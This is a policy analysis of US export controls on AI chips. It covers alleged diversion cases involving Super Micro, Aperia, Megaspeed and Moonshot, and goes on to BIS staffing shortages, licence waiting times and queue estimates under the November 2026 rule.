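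AsiaOne's *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* reports that Bloomberg identified Company-1 as OBON, a Bangkok company, and named Alibaba as one of the final customers. Alibaba denies having business ties with OBON, Super Micro or the brokers. HeadTopics' *Thai-based OBON Corp. Suspected of Smuggling Super Micro Servers to China* reports that OBON's chief executive also denies involvement.

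Sending the servers to China required a licence, and prosecutors say nobody had one. The sale to Company-1 probably didn't require one. Many of the servers left the United States for Super Micro's own facilities in Taiwan, so American customs records may have shown only a transfer within the company. If the seller had needed to apply for a licence to sell to Company-1, the application would have given BIS the buyer's name as early as 2024.

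The application would also have contained lies. The defendants allegedly used false documents to convince Super Micro's compliance staff that Company-1 was the end user, and they could have given the same documents to BIS. The documents included false leases meant to suggest that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for the servers it was buying, according to NonPro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). A licensing officer who asked where the servers would go might have received the leases and accepted them.

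But Super Micro's compliance staff were suspicious enough to hold some shipments and begin audits. According to the indictment, Liaw and Chang obstructed them and worked to have the holds lifted. Liaw was a senior vice president and board member. A licensing officer would have had similar grounds for suspicion but would not have worked for Liaw's company. This is probably the best reason to think a licence requirement would have helped here, even with false papers in the file.

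The dates also suggest that a licence requirement could have mattered. Exporters were due to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement on 15 May 2025, and the $510 million in shipments were made in the few weeks before. The defendants may have been rushing to ship before each sale needed a licence application. The timing could also be a coincidence, as the Justice Department gave no reason for the surge when it announced the charges.

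Prosecutors say the defendants set out non-working replicas of the servers for a Super Micro audit in August 2025. Some of those replicas were in place for a Commerce Department inspection in December, about seven months after the spring shipments. An inspector who only counted machines could have found the right number. The inspection may still have helped the prosecution, because the indictment accuses Sun of making false statements to a Commerce officer during it. If BIS had licensed the first sales in 2024, it could have inspected those servers before approving more.

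### The Singapore prosecutions

Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, so its prosecutors have relied on fraud law. They accuse several buyers of lying to Dell, Super Micro and Asus about who would use the servers they bought. An exporter applying for a US licence would have passed the same statements on to BIS.

Singapore police raided 22 locations in February 2025 after an anonymous tip-off, and prosecutors charged three men the next day, according to CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports*. By November 2026 they had charged five people and six companies, according to Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore*. No court has convicted any of them. The former chief executive of the Aperia companies, which are at the centre of the case, is contesting all the charges, and so are three of the companies, The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case* reports.

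No one has proved that any of these servers reached China, either. Singapore's authorities have publicly traced them only as far as Malaysia, and say only that the servers may have contained Nvidia chips.

The latest charges concern 917 servers that Aperia International sold to two other companies between May 2024 and February 2025 for more than $100 million. If the total was only slightly more than that, the average price was about $109,000 per server. At the $27,000 per H200 that Forkast reported, the chips alone in an eight-chip server would cost $216,000. Many of the 917 servers may therefore have held older chips, fewer chips or no AI chips at all.

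Selling advanced chips to Aperia did not require a US licence at the time, unless Aperia had a parent company in China. One of the accused, a Chinese national, controlled another buyer, Luxuriate Your Life. The US test depends on where a parent company has its headquarters, so it presumably does not cover a Singapore company owned directly by a Chinese individual.

If Dell had needed a licence in 2024, it would have named an Aperia company as the end user. Aperia had a cloud services company, a believable buyer of servers, so an officer might well have approved the first orders.

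Since November 2026, a sale of advanced chips from one Singapore company to another has also needed a licence. Aperia resold the servers in 41 transactions. Had that rule applied at the time, it would have had to get BIS's permission for them or break US law repeatedly. One of its two customers was called NJ Global Financial, and a licensing officer might have asked why a company with that name wanted so many servers. Prosecutors have brought 35 charges against NJ Global Financial, apparently one for each purchase.

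A prompt visit to Aperia might also have shown that the servers were gone. But BIS would have needed a reason to choose Aperia, and the tip-off went to Singapore.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed started in 2023 and became the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Bloomberg estimates that its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. US authorities suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips to China. The company denies wrongdoing, and NDTV's *Months Before Nvidia Row, US Urged Indonesia To Raid Megaspeed Unit* (2026) notes no public finding that it broke the rules.

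The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, according to The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026), which summarises a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments. In June 2025 BIS agents visited the company with Singapore police and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the same month. BIS did not add it to the Entity List until 23 November 2026, more than two years after Commerce may have first suspected it.

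Most of Megaspeed's purchases probably needed no licence, because its parent company, Swiftdata, is in Singapore. Bloomberg describes Megaspeed as a spin-off from a Chinese gaming business. If a Chinese company still owned it after November 2023, its suppliers did need licences.

An application would have shown a very young company placing very large orders, but not necessarily who was paying for them. According to Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal*, the Financial Times found that Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, had provided finance through Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix, which pledged its business as collateral. A standard application does not require the buyer to name its lenders. An officer who asked anyway would have had good reason to find out whether the chips were for Alibaba. BIS has now blacklisted Apex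 as well. Alibaba says that the blacklisting is a mistake, that Apex never diverted chips, and that it will challenge the decision.

A licence requirement would have made the biggest difference once BIS became suspicious. Without one, Megaspeed could keep buying until BIS acted or its suppliers stopped selling. A requirement would have made each sale wait for BIS's approval, and BIS could have refused because of its doubts, even without proof.

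Nvidia's decision to stop selling to Megaspeed was a weaker barrier. Chris McGuire, the former US official who criticised the approvals for China, claims that Megaspeed went on buying chips afterwards and asks whether the ban covered Megaspeed's subsidiaries, according to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026). Shipping records reviewed by Reuters show Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary importing Nvidia hardware between 2024 and 2026, some of it from a subsidiary of Gigabyte. This fits McGuire's claim, although the later deliveries may have been old orders or equipment from a reseller.

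It's less certain that BIS would have used the power to refuse. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said four agencies had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months and the decision belonged to Commerce. Reuters had reported in June 2026 that the US was holding back more than 100 other listings as the administration tried to avoid friction with Beijing, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal*. The same caution could have influenced licensing. But Defense, State and Energy can review licence applications and appeal an approval, so if any of them were among Bessent's four agencies, they would have had a formal way to object to each sale.

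Singapore and the United States also failed to share what they knew. Singapore police began investigating Megaspeed and other companies in February 2025 to find out whether servers declared for Malaysia had gone on to another country. Singapore's home affairs ministry says it learned of the American interest only from the June inspection. The police asked for help getting records from Super Micro, which had supplied servers, and say they have received little, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences*. They found too little evidence to charge Huang over the declarations, but their investigation of Megaspeed continues. If the American sales had needed licences, US officials could have compared the licence files with Singapore's export declarations without waiting for Super Micro.

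In early 2026 Indonesian police searched the premises of Megaspeed's local subsidiary at the FBI's request and found server racks, apparently still packed, but no chips. An anonymous Indonesian official told The Straits Times that investigators believe much of Megaspeed's hardware went to China through Indonesia (*Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*, 2026). No government has confirmed this publicly. The search suggests that a physical check could have revealed missing hardware, but the police searched after billions of dollars' worth had been delivered.

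### Moonshot in Thailand

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused the Chinese company Moonshot of breaking US export controls. He wrote that it had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had "accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models", according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026).

Later accounts often turn this into the claim that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model in Thailand. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, for example, does so in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*. Kratsios did accuse Moonshot of building K3 by copying the behaviour of an Anthropic model, but the quotation above does not include where Moonshot trained it.

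Other reports suggest that Moonshot used chips in China. According to Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips*, The Information reported that Moonshot trained K3 partly on Blackwell chips from at least two Chinese cloud providers because no single provider had enough. Bloomberg then obtained documents in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with B300 chips inside China, though Moonshot disputes the documents, according to Stan (2026), *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*. These accounts do not necessarily conflict, since Moonshot could have used several sites and a Chinese cloud provider can have a data centre in Thailand.

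If Moonshot bought the GB300 servers, even through a subsidiary, the seller needed a licence. If it only rented computing power from a Thai operator, the operator's supplier probably didn't need one at the time. BIS now says that a licence was always required for chips whose main remote user is a Chinese company, but it published that interpretation four months after Kratsios's accusation.

An application for a sale to the Thai operator would have named the operator. It would have revealed Moonshot only if Moonshot was already a customer and the operator disclosed it. That disclosure would have given BIS strong grounds to refuse the licence or to limit how much computing power Moonshot could rent. If the operator had signed up Moonshot after delivery, BIS would probably have learned of it only from the operator's contracts or usage records.

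### What licensing changes

Purchases by foreign subsidiaries are the easiest to catch. Tech Times reports that Chinese companies set up subsidiaries in places such as Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan, and that these subsidiaries then acquired advanced chips, sometimes on the assumption that US controls did not apply. BIS issued its May 2026 guidance in response to an anonymous memo claiming that the administration had in effect removed all limits on such sales.

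If an exporter applies and names the Chinese parent, BIS can refuse the licence, as it reportedly did when ByteDance and Alibaba applied. The control failed when exporters decided they didn't have to apply. The new destination requirement makes that mistake less likely in the five countries, because a supplier has to apply whether or not it thinks the buyer counts as Chinese.

Renting is often just as open. A data centre known as A201 is due to open in Malaysia in 2027 with hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia servers and is expected to serve a Chinese technology group, according to New York Times reporting cited in Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. If the operator names that customer in a licence application, BIS will have to decide whether to allow the arrangement, but it will not need investigators to identify the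 customer.

| | Smuggling through another buyer | Purchase by a Chinese company's subsidiary | Rental from a foreign operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence needed before November 2026 | For the shipment to China, but usually not for the first sale | Yes | Usually not |
| Licence needed now in the five countries | For the first sale too | Yes | For new chips, unless the operator is American and has few Chinese customers; sometimes for installed chips |
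| What a truthful application shows | The plan to send the chips to China | The Chinese parent | The operator and any known Chinese customers |
| What a dishonest applicant can hide | The real destination | The parent, behind nominee owners | The customers |
| Most useful later check | Finding and testing the servers | Tracing ownership | Examining contracts and usage records |

Smuggling is the hardest of the three to stop by requiring a licence application, because smugglers already lie to their suppliers. Licensing can still make smuggling slower and riskier. The buyer has to convince a licensing officer as well as a salesperson, and BIS can stop later sales if it finds a problem with the first.

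### How many chips are involved

The sums in these cases give a rough idea of how many chips were involved. At $27,000 per H200, $510 million would buy about 19,000 chips, and the full $2.5 billion that Company-1 spent would buy about 93,000. The true numbers are probably lower, because server prices also cover memory, networking and other parts.

Megaspeed's $4.6 billion would buy another 170,000 chips. The number of chips diverted through the two buyers could therefore be anywhere from under 19,000 to about 260,000. The low figure includes only the spring 2025 shipments that prosecutors say went to China. The high figure is right only if every server either company bought ended up there, which nobody has shown. Even 260,000 is less than a third of the 879,000 chips that BIS approved for Chinese companies in about six months, though few of those had shipped by July.

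This range covers only two buyers, so total smuggling could be much larger. It also leaves out silicon that was not shipped in Nvidia servers. In a letter (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar*, 2026), the committee's chair, John Moolenaar, says that Huawei used a front company, Sophgo, to obtain millions of dies from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC in 2023 and 2024. Dies are the pieces of silicon that go into finished chips, in this case Huawei's Ascend AI processors. If he is right, this case involved far more parts than any of the server cases. A licence application from TSMC would have named Sophgo, and a licensing officer would have had to discover the connection to Huawei.

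Renting probably provides more computing power than the known smuggling cases. ChinaTalk's rough model put the rented clusters that Chinese firms could use for leading models at the equivalent of 1.2 million H100s. An H200 has almost the same TPP as an H100, so this is more than four times the high estimate for Company-1 and Megaspeed. The comparison is uncertain because the smuggling figure comes from sales values and an assumed price, and ChinaTalk estimated the capacity available to companies rather than their actual use.

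The share of Chinese AI training done on rented foreign chips is even harder to work out. Fedasiuk calls the amount available in Southeast Asia "hard to assess". He points out that Singapore accounted for nearly 20% of Nvidia's revenue in 2025, although no major AI developer has its headquarters there. But sales through Singapore are a poor guide to where chips end up. The companies Singapore is investigating, for instance, bought servers there and sent them straight to Malaysia.

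Fedasiuk also cites research by a former OpenAI employee who found that nearly every leading Chinese model was trained on advanced chips. That would show how much Chinese developers depend on such chips, but not whether they rented them abroad, smuggled them or bought them legally. Estimating the rented share would require tracing each model's training to particular data centres. Public reports differ even on the country where Kimi K3, one of the most closely studied models, was trained.

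### Why the known cases are a biased sample

A tip-off started the Singapore prosecutions, and the volume of Company-1's purchases made Super Micro's own staff suspicious. Megaspeed was the biggest buyer in its region. A trader who buys five servers a year and stays on good terms with his partners is much less likely to be noticed. The known cases are therefore probably larger than the typical diversion, and they may make diversion look easier to detect than it is.

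Prosecutors also concentrate on people they can reach. US agents arrested Liaw and Sun in California, while Chang is still free. This focus may make suppliers with American staff look more important than they are.

Rental hardly appears in court records because it was mostly legal, so prosecutions alone make smuggling look like China's main source of foreign computing power. The number of prosecutions also depends on the number of investigators. The Commerce and Justice departments say they have charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the current administration, but that could reflect more enforcement, more smuggling or both.

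The public cases also leave out failed attempts. If a supplier refuses a suspicious order, or a buyer gives up because he does not want to lie to the US government, there is usually no diversion and no public case. These cases all involve people who were allegedly willing to lie or companies that found ways to keep buying. A licence requirement may look less effective against them than it would be against more cautious buyers.

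BIS could better estimate the diversion rate by inspecting some buyers at random. It now checks most buyers because something looks suspicious, so its results cannot show how common diversion is among ordinary buyers. Suppose it visited 50 randomly chosen buyers of AI servers in the five countries and found chips missing at five of them. That would suggest a diversion rate of 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 22%. Inspectors would have to test some of the servers as well as count them, and they would still miss Chinese customers who rent the servers.

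## Staffing, waiting times and the effect of more applications

BIS took an average of 62 days to process a licence application in 2025, up from 38 days in fiscal 2023. It also processed about a fifth fewer applications, and its staff has shrunk by about a fifth since 2024. The November rule will bring in more applications, and those for AI chips are likely to be harder than average to process.

### Waiting times since 2023

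The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed nearly 38,000 applications for goods of every kind in fiscal 2023, which ended that September, and approved 85% of them, according to a Bloomberg story in Transport Topics. BIS told Congress in its annual report that it processed about 30,500 in calendar 2025. By January 2026 waits were the longest in more than 30 years, according to *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* (2026), by the lawyers Timura and Toussaint.

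Most of the increase came before President Trump returned to office. The annual report gives an average of 60 days for calendar 2024, so the average had already risen by 22 of the 24 days. In the letter that the Senate Banking Committee published in July, Senator Warren compares 2025 only with 2023, which makes the current administration look responsible for the whole increase.

| Period | Applications covered | Number processed | Average wait |
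|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2023 | All | Nearly 38,000 | 38 days |
| Calendar 2024 | All | No figure | 60 days |
| First half of 2025 | Chip companies' exports to allied countries | No figure | 76 days |
| Calendar 2025 | All | About 30,500 | 62 days |

The 76-day figure comes from the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that collected data from members such as Intel and AMD. It covers older and leading-edge chips going to allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom. A person familiar with BIS's operations told Bloomberg that chips for allied countries need a licence only if they could be used in missiles or if the end user is on a US blacklist. If so, the association measured a small group of difficult cases, and comparing its figure with the 38-day average for all goods exaggerates the slowdown.

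Exporters report much longer waits than BIS does. CSIS, a Washington think tank, surveyed 31 exporters between January and March 2026 for *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*. Of those who answered the question, 56% said their reviews took more than 180 days on average, and a third reported an average of 300 days or more. Only 22% reported an average within the 90-day limit. The US-China Business Council, an association of American companies that trade with China, also conducted a survey, *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026). Some companies in that survey had applications pending for one to two years, while 56% said comparable applications had taken one to three months before this administration.

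These surveys may be consistent with BIS's average. CSIS found its respondents through three industry associations that have an interest in faster licensing, and it acknowledges that companies with bad experiences were more likely to answer. About two-thirds of respondents were in the semiconductor industry, whose exports tend to get closer scrutiny than most. The survey also gives each company's average equal weight, however many applications the company files.

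BIS's average covers only applications that the agency has finished processing, so an application that has been waiting for 18 months has no effect on the average until BIS decides it. If, for example, 1,000 applications had each been waiting for a year at the end of 2025, including their waits so far would have raised the average from 62 days to about 72. Warren asked BIS how many applications it had received and how many it had processed, which would help to show how many were unfinished.

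### How many people have left

Congress funded 403 positions at BIS in fiscal 2013 and 585 in fiscal 2024, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2025). Bloomberg reported in April 2026, citing the federal Office of Personnel Management, that BIS had lost 101 employees, or 19%, since 2024. That implies a fall from about 530 employees to about 430. If the two counts are comparable, BIS had about 50 vacancies even before the departures.

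Warren's figure of a roughly 20% staff loss is for the whole Commerce Department, which also runs the census and the weather service. She takes it from GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2026), which covers how agencies cut staff, especially recent hires, after presidential directives in early 2025. BIS happens to have lost about the same share of its staff.

Licence applications go to BIS's Export Administration unit, which also writes the rules. Bloomberg took the 218 employees in the unit's fiscal 2025 budget request and used LinkedIn profiles, the agency's website and interviews to find out who was still there. Nearly a fifth had left, which would be about 40 people. According to some of Bloomberg's sources, they included at least 15 licensing officers. The count doesn't include replacements, so the unit's net loss may be smaller.

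The unit also lost a lot of experience. Ten of its 12 most senior posts changed hands between the start of 2025 and April 2026, and some had three holders in that time. Nine of the senior officials who left had worked at BIS for ten years or more. Those who left included the director responsible for semiconductor licensing. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a Democrat on the House committee that oversees export controls, blames the departures on the administration's distrust of career staff. The person familiar with BIS's operations says that many of those who left were disgruntled and did not want to change how they worked.

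BIS's International Policy Office, which worked on country-specific policy and cooperation with allies, had no staff in April, according to several people who spoke to Bloomberg. That could matter a good deal for the ten racks bound for Johor, because someone else at BIS or in another department now has to judge Malaysia's export controls and its cooperation on enforcement.

Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025) reports that BIS had made no long-term workforce plan since 2016. Officials told GAO that "volatility in the fiscal environment" discouraged them from forecasting beyond the next budget request. This is understandable, but BIS therefore lost 15 licensing officers without having estimated how many it needed. It has since been hiring, mainly for enforcement.

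### Why applications take longer

A likely cause of the rise in the average from 38 days to 60 is the added work that GAO describes. BIS had more to review as the government tightened controls on China and Russia, and it had taken over responsibility for some firearms exports from the State Department. These cases may have taken longer to review than the ones BIS was used to. The recent departures cannot explain the rise, because BIS still had nearly all of those people in 2024.

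The departures may have made more difference in 2025. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) links slower processing to staff turnover and the government shutdown, among other factors. The official average processing time rose by only two days that year, but applications fell by 15% between 2024 and 2025, according to Bloomberg's source. A smaller workload would normally shorten the wait, so the departures may have cancelled out an improvement.

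The 43-day shutdown, from 1 October to 12 November 2025, fell outside fiscal 2025, the year in the annual report's title, but inside calendar 2025, the year for which BIS gives its average. If BIS did no licensing during the shutdown and otherwise worked through applications in order at a steady pace, every application it finished in the last seven weeks of the year would have taken 43 days longer. These would make up about 15% of the year's total, so the shutdown would have added six or seven days to the annual average. On this estimate, BIS would have been slightly faster in 2025 than in 2024 without the shutdown, though it also had fewer applications. The shutdown cannot explain the 76 days that chip companies reported for the first half of the year.

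A pause in licensing might explain those 76 days. Bloomberg reports that soon after the administration took office, licensing officers were told to suspend all processing temporarily. The pause lasted for months and was in force in March 2025, according to one source and photographs of an officer's written procedures. Under Secretary Kessler probably did not start it. Warren's letter cites a trade-press report of a licensing backlog from 20 February 2025, a week before his confirmation hearing.

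At a staff meeting in February 2026, Kessler reportedly insisted that there was no pause and that BIS's statistics showed no change in the issuing of licences, and some of the audience groaned. He may have meant that there was no pause at that time, which would not contradict the reports about early 2025. Bloomberg's source inside or close to the agency says the account is false.

Several people told Bloomberg that since 2025 Kessler has insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence, and that he has a computer system for doing so. His predecessors rarely got involved in individual applications. Under the regulations, the under secretary settles appeals but has no defined role before that. The same people said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also often demands the final word, and that he has delayed chip licences.

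No under secretary could study every application, because BIS processed about 120 per working day in 2025 and spending even five minutes on each would take ten hours a day. Kessler presumably lets most through after a quick look and holds a few. That would produce what the available figures show, a fairly stable average processing time for finished applications and very long waits for some companies. The person familiar with BIS's operations denies that Lutnick is involved in this way. The same person accepts that the administration has taken more control of the agency's work but says this has not caused a backlog.

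BIS has also had other work. It says it has opened more national-security investigations into imports, which can lead to tariffs, than it did under any previous administration. Exporters made 35,516 inquiries by phone and email in fiscal 2025, about 15% more than the year before, though they filed fewer applications. Tom's Hardware's *US export control agency has lost nearly a fifth of its licensing* links the 76-day average to chip exports to the Gulf, where the United States required matching investment and officials had to negotiate each licence separately. But that average is for exports to countries like Canada and Japan, so the Gulf deals could have affected it only by occupying the same staff.

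### Is there a backlog?

The Semiconductor Industry Association told the Commerce Department that delays had held up billions of dollars of exports. BIS's annual report describes its processing as expeditious and notes that the average of 62 days is well below the 90-day limit. This is a weak defence, because many applications could have taken far longer than 90 days even with that average.

Bloomberg's source gave two reasons why BIS processed fewer applications in 2025: the shutdown and a 15% fall in the number filed. Two other people told Bloomberg that the number of processed licences fell by about 25%. The two reasons could explain that drop without staff losses or interference by senior officials. If BIS did no licensing during the 43-day shutdown and otherwise kept the same pace relative to applications received, 15% fewer applications would reduce its output for the year by almost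 exactly 25% in total.

On the same figures, though, BIS ended 2025 with a lot of unfinished work. A 25% fall to 30,500 implies that it processed about 40,700 applications in 2024. If it also received that many in 2024, it received about 34,600 in 2025 and processed 4,100 fewer than it received. The true shortfall may be smaller, since licensing slowed during the shutdown but did not stop, according to the annual report, and exporters may have withdrawn some applications. But a six-week shutdown would leave a backlog in any licensing office, and the administration's case is stronger if it denies only that its officials caused the backlog.

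The reason applications fell is less clear. BIS names no particular cause, but trade tensions may have reduced demand for licences, and delays may have contributed. Several companies told CSIS that they had stopped pursuing some business because they could not predict how long a licence would take, and 20% were reorganising their operations to avoid certain controlled goods. If long waits led exporters to give up, the fall in applications is partly a result of the slowdown and does little to excuse it.

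### The queue in rough numbers

BIS does not publish the number of applications waiting for a decision, but a standard result in the study of queues, Little's law, gives an estimate:

applications pending = applications per year × average wait in years

For fiscal 2023 this gives 38,000 × 38/365, or about 4,000, and for 2025 it gives 30,500 × 62/365, or about 5,200. The law assumes that applications arrive about as fast as BIS finishes them, which was probably not true in 2025, so the 2025 estimate is likely too low.

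If Export Administration had filled all 218 of its budgeted positions in 2023 and had lost 40 of those people by 2025, the number of pending applications per person rose from about 18 to about 29. Not all of these people handle licences, but the comparison suggests that those who do had more pending applications each, on average, even though fewer new ones were coming in.

As another illustration, suppose BIS receives 2,000 more applications a year than its staff can close. At the 2025 pace, it finishes about 84 a day, counting weekends, so clearing the backlog added after one year would take 24 days. A newly filed application would then wait 24 days longer than before, or 86 days on average.

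| Applications per year beyond what staff can close | Added wait after one year | Added wait after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6 days | 12 days |
| 2,000 | 24 days | 48 days |
| 5,000 | 60 days | 120 days |

The table assumes that BIS takes applications in order, that the new ones need as much work as the old ones, that exporters do not withdraw any, and that the agency hires nobody. It also assumes that BIS was working at full capacity in 2025. That may be wrong, because BIS processed 30,500 applications that year despite a long shutdown. At the same daily pace, it could have processed about 34,600 in a full year. If the number of other applications stayed at 30,500, BIS could then process 2,000 more without longer waiting times. If it is still receiving 34,600, as the estimate for 2025 suggests, the extra 2,000 would lengthen waiting times.

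Applications for AI chips are handled separately from those for firearms and machine tools. Most probably go to one division, which has far fewer officers than the unit as a whole. If this division could close 3,000 applications a year (an invented figure), an extra 500 would add about 61 days to its exporters' wait after a year, even though they would be less than 2% of everything BIS handles. Officers from other divisions could help with routine checks, but few could tell whether two data centres are linked.

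### How many applications the November rule may add

The November rule covers many more buyers than BIS's January 2026 rule on chips for China, which the agency expected to produce about 100 more applications a year. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, so BIS has to process the applications but did not decide how many sales should need them.

The number of applications depends more on how many buyers and suppliers there are than on how many chips they trade. The 879,000 chips that BIS approved for Chinese companies took only 21 applications, an average of about 42,000 chips each. A small operator in Bangkok that buys two servers from each of three suppliers could need three applications.

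A guess at the number of buyers gives a rough figure. Malaysia alone has 55 data centres, though not all of them need licensed chips. Suppose 150 buyers across the five countries need licensed chips, and suppliers file four applications a year for each. That makes 600 applications, about 2% of BIS's total in 2025. If BIS could not absorb any of them, they would add about a week to the average wait after a year. But an application that involves tracing a tenant's owners might take as much work as four ordinary ones. In that case, the 600 would equal 2,400 ordinary applications in workload and add about 29 days.

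Resales within the five countries could push the number of applications much higher. Aperia, a small reseller, made 41 resales in Singapore in about nine months. It would have filed 41 applications if each resale had needed its own, but only two if BIS had granted one licence for each of its two customers. The number of applications may therefore depend as much on how many sales BIS lets an exporter put in one application as on how many companies are in the market.

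Other parts of the rule will also add applications. Exporters to countries on the older list, such as Vietnam, have to apply too, though the presumption of approval should make most of those quick to process. The February deadline for data centres that already serve Chinese tenants will bring a burst of applications this winter. Perhaps few of these operators clearly need a licence, but the rule is vague, so cautious ones may apply anyway.

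The exclusion for American companies could reduce applications by taking a large share of Malaysian imports out of the queue, though BIS would still have to read the monthly reports. Licences generally last four years, so if BIS approves a buyer's expected purchases for the whole period, applications could be highest in the first year.

### What officers do when they have too many cases

An overloaded licensing office works more slowly, and it is also likely to cut back on the work that makes applications useful for finding out about end use. Suppose an officer has eight hours for each case and her caseload grows by a quarter. To keep up, she has to finish each case in about six and a half hours. She still has to classify the chips and refer the application to other departments, but she can skip an afternoon with the Malaysian company registry, because nobody will notice unless the buyer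 later turns out to be a front.

The same goes for comparing applications with one another, since an officer trying to clear a backlog will look at each application separately.

BIS could save more time by treating groups of applications alike, either by quickly approving repeat orders from buyers it knows or by granting large licences that cover several years of deliveries. Much of this is sensible, since a tenth order of the same server for a Thai bank deserves less attention than a first order from an unknown company. But smugglers could learn what a routine application looks like. The buyer in the Super Micro case had already placed many orders, and a multi-year licence would have given it time to divert the servers before BIS looked at it again.

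The administration says the agency it inherited approved too many licences. According to the annual report, BIS granted more than 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List under President Biden, mostly for Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, and only 16 new ones in the last three quarters of 2025. A White House spokesman told Bloomberg that the days of "lackadaisically rubberstamping decisions" were over. On this view, applicants wait longer because proper reviews take more time.

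This argument has some merit, because a 38-day average doesn't measure how good the decisions were. But 2,100 licences over four years is about 500 a year, or little more than 1% of BIS's work, so stricter treatment of these companies can't account for much of the overall delay. Refusing an application also takes very little time if the policy is to refuse nearly all of them, and an application that waits a year has not necessarily been under review for that whole time.

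Some long waits may amount to refusals. While BIS leaves an application undecided, the exporter cannot ship the chips and gets neither the reasons nor the right of appeal that come with a denial. BIS also avoids announcing a refusal that might upset a foreign government during trade talks. Several companies told CSIS that applications for certain countries, mainly China, seemed to be stuck at the final stage until BIS's leaders decided on a policy. CSIS does not object to holding such applications, but it argues that BIS should tell exporters their applications are on hold and give them an estimated timetable.

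Leaving a suspicious buyer's application unanswered protects national security about as well as a denial would, but it does little to help BIS tell buyers apart. An honest operator in Johor and a front company both wait, and neither learns what would persuade BIS to grant a licence. The honest operator may give up and buy other hardware, while the front company looks for a supplier in a country that needs no licence. BIS would then receive fewer applications from the buyers that worry it least.

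Delay also favours companies with connections. When industry representatives complain to Under Secretary Kessler about slow licences, he tells companies to call him, according to several of Bloomberg's sources. Some companies in the CSIS survey had hired law firms with personal ties to BIS officials just to find out what was happening to their applications. A call may speed up one licence, but it doesn't shorten the queue, and a small server maker in Taiwan is less likely than Nvidia to have direct access to Kessler.

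### Would more staff be enough?

More licensing officers would directly help shorten waiting times if applications are waiting for an officer to start work. If officers have finished and the applications are waiting for Kessler or Lutnick, new officers would mostly add to that queue.

Suppose an application spends 45 days with officers and other departments and then 17 days with senior officials, 62 in all. This split is invented, since nobody outside the government knows the real one. If BIS hired enough people to cut the first stage by a third, the wait would fall to 47 days. But if senior officials could clear only 120 applications a day and the larger staff sent them 130, the backlog at the final stage would grow by ten a day, and within a few months exporters would lose most of the time they had gained.

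Exporters describe delays at the start of the process as well as holds at final approval. Respondents to the CSIS survey complained that BIS took a long time to assign an officer to a new application and that too few of its staff understood semiconductors. Both complaints are to be expected after the departure of experienced officers.

The holds on Chinese business explain only part of the long waits. Companies for which China was a primary market reported a median wait of 210 days. The median for the other companies was 135 days, still more than twice BIS's average. This is weak evidence, because the second group had only seven companies and CSIS did not ask companies to separate their Chinese applications from the rest.

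The US-China Business Council's survey suggests the delays arise mostly inside BIS. Only 30% of respondents thought BIS followed its own procedures and timelines to a great or moderate extent, while 47% thought the same of other agencies, such as the Defense Technology Security Administration and the Department of Energy. But exporters deal mainly with BIS and may blame it for delays that began elsewhere.

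CSIS recommends hiring more licensing officers, especially ones with technical expertise, and letting career staff decide routine and low-risk cases. Delegating those cases would cost almost nothing and give senior officials more time for difficult ones, perhaps including a large order from a new company in Johor. Kessler could keep the power to stop any licence but use it only for categories he had named in advance.

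Delegation would probably help less with AI chips than with other goods, because after the Megaspeed scandal few career officials would want to approve a large sale to Southeast Asia without asking their superiors. It also makes sense for political appointees to decide such cases, since they answer to Congress and these decisions often involve foreign policy. Nazak Nikakhtar, who performed the under secretary's duties in Trump's first term, praised Kessler's use of strict case-by-case licensing in the agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

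Senior officials can also get applications approved when they want to. Between December 2025 and May 2026, while companies were telling CSIS about waits of more than 180 days, BIS approved the 21 applications for Chinese companies after the president decided to allow those sales. This does not prove that other applications were delayed by a lack of interest, but it suggests that a staff shortage need not hold up a licence the administration cares about.

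A House bill would require BIS to report every quarter how many applications it had received, put on hold, or referred to another agency, according to Congress Docket's *H.R. 8289*. The reports would also show how many applications a licensing officer had signed off, how many a second official had countersigned, and how many BIS had validated. If hundreds had an officer's signature but no final approval, Congress would know that hiring more officers would not fix the delays. BIS would also have to report median and average times to the two committees by country and type of goods, so they could see, for example, how long a licence for AI servers bound for Malaysia typically takes.

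## Costs to exporters and to partner countries

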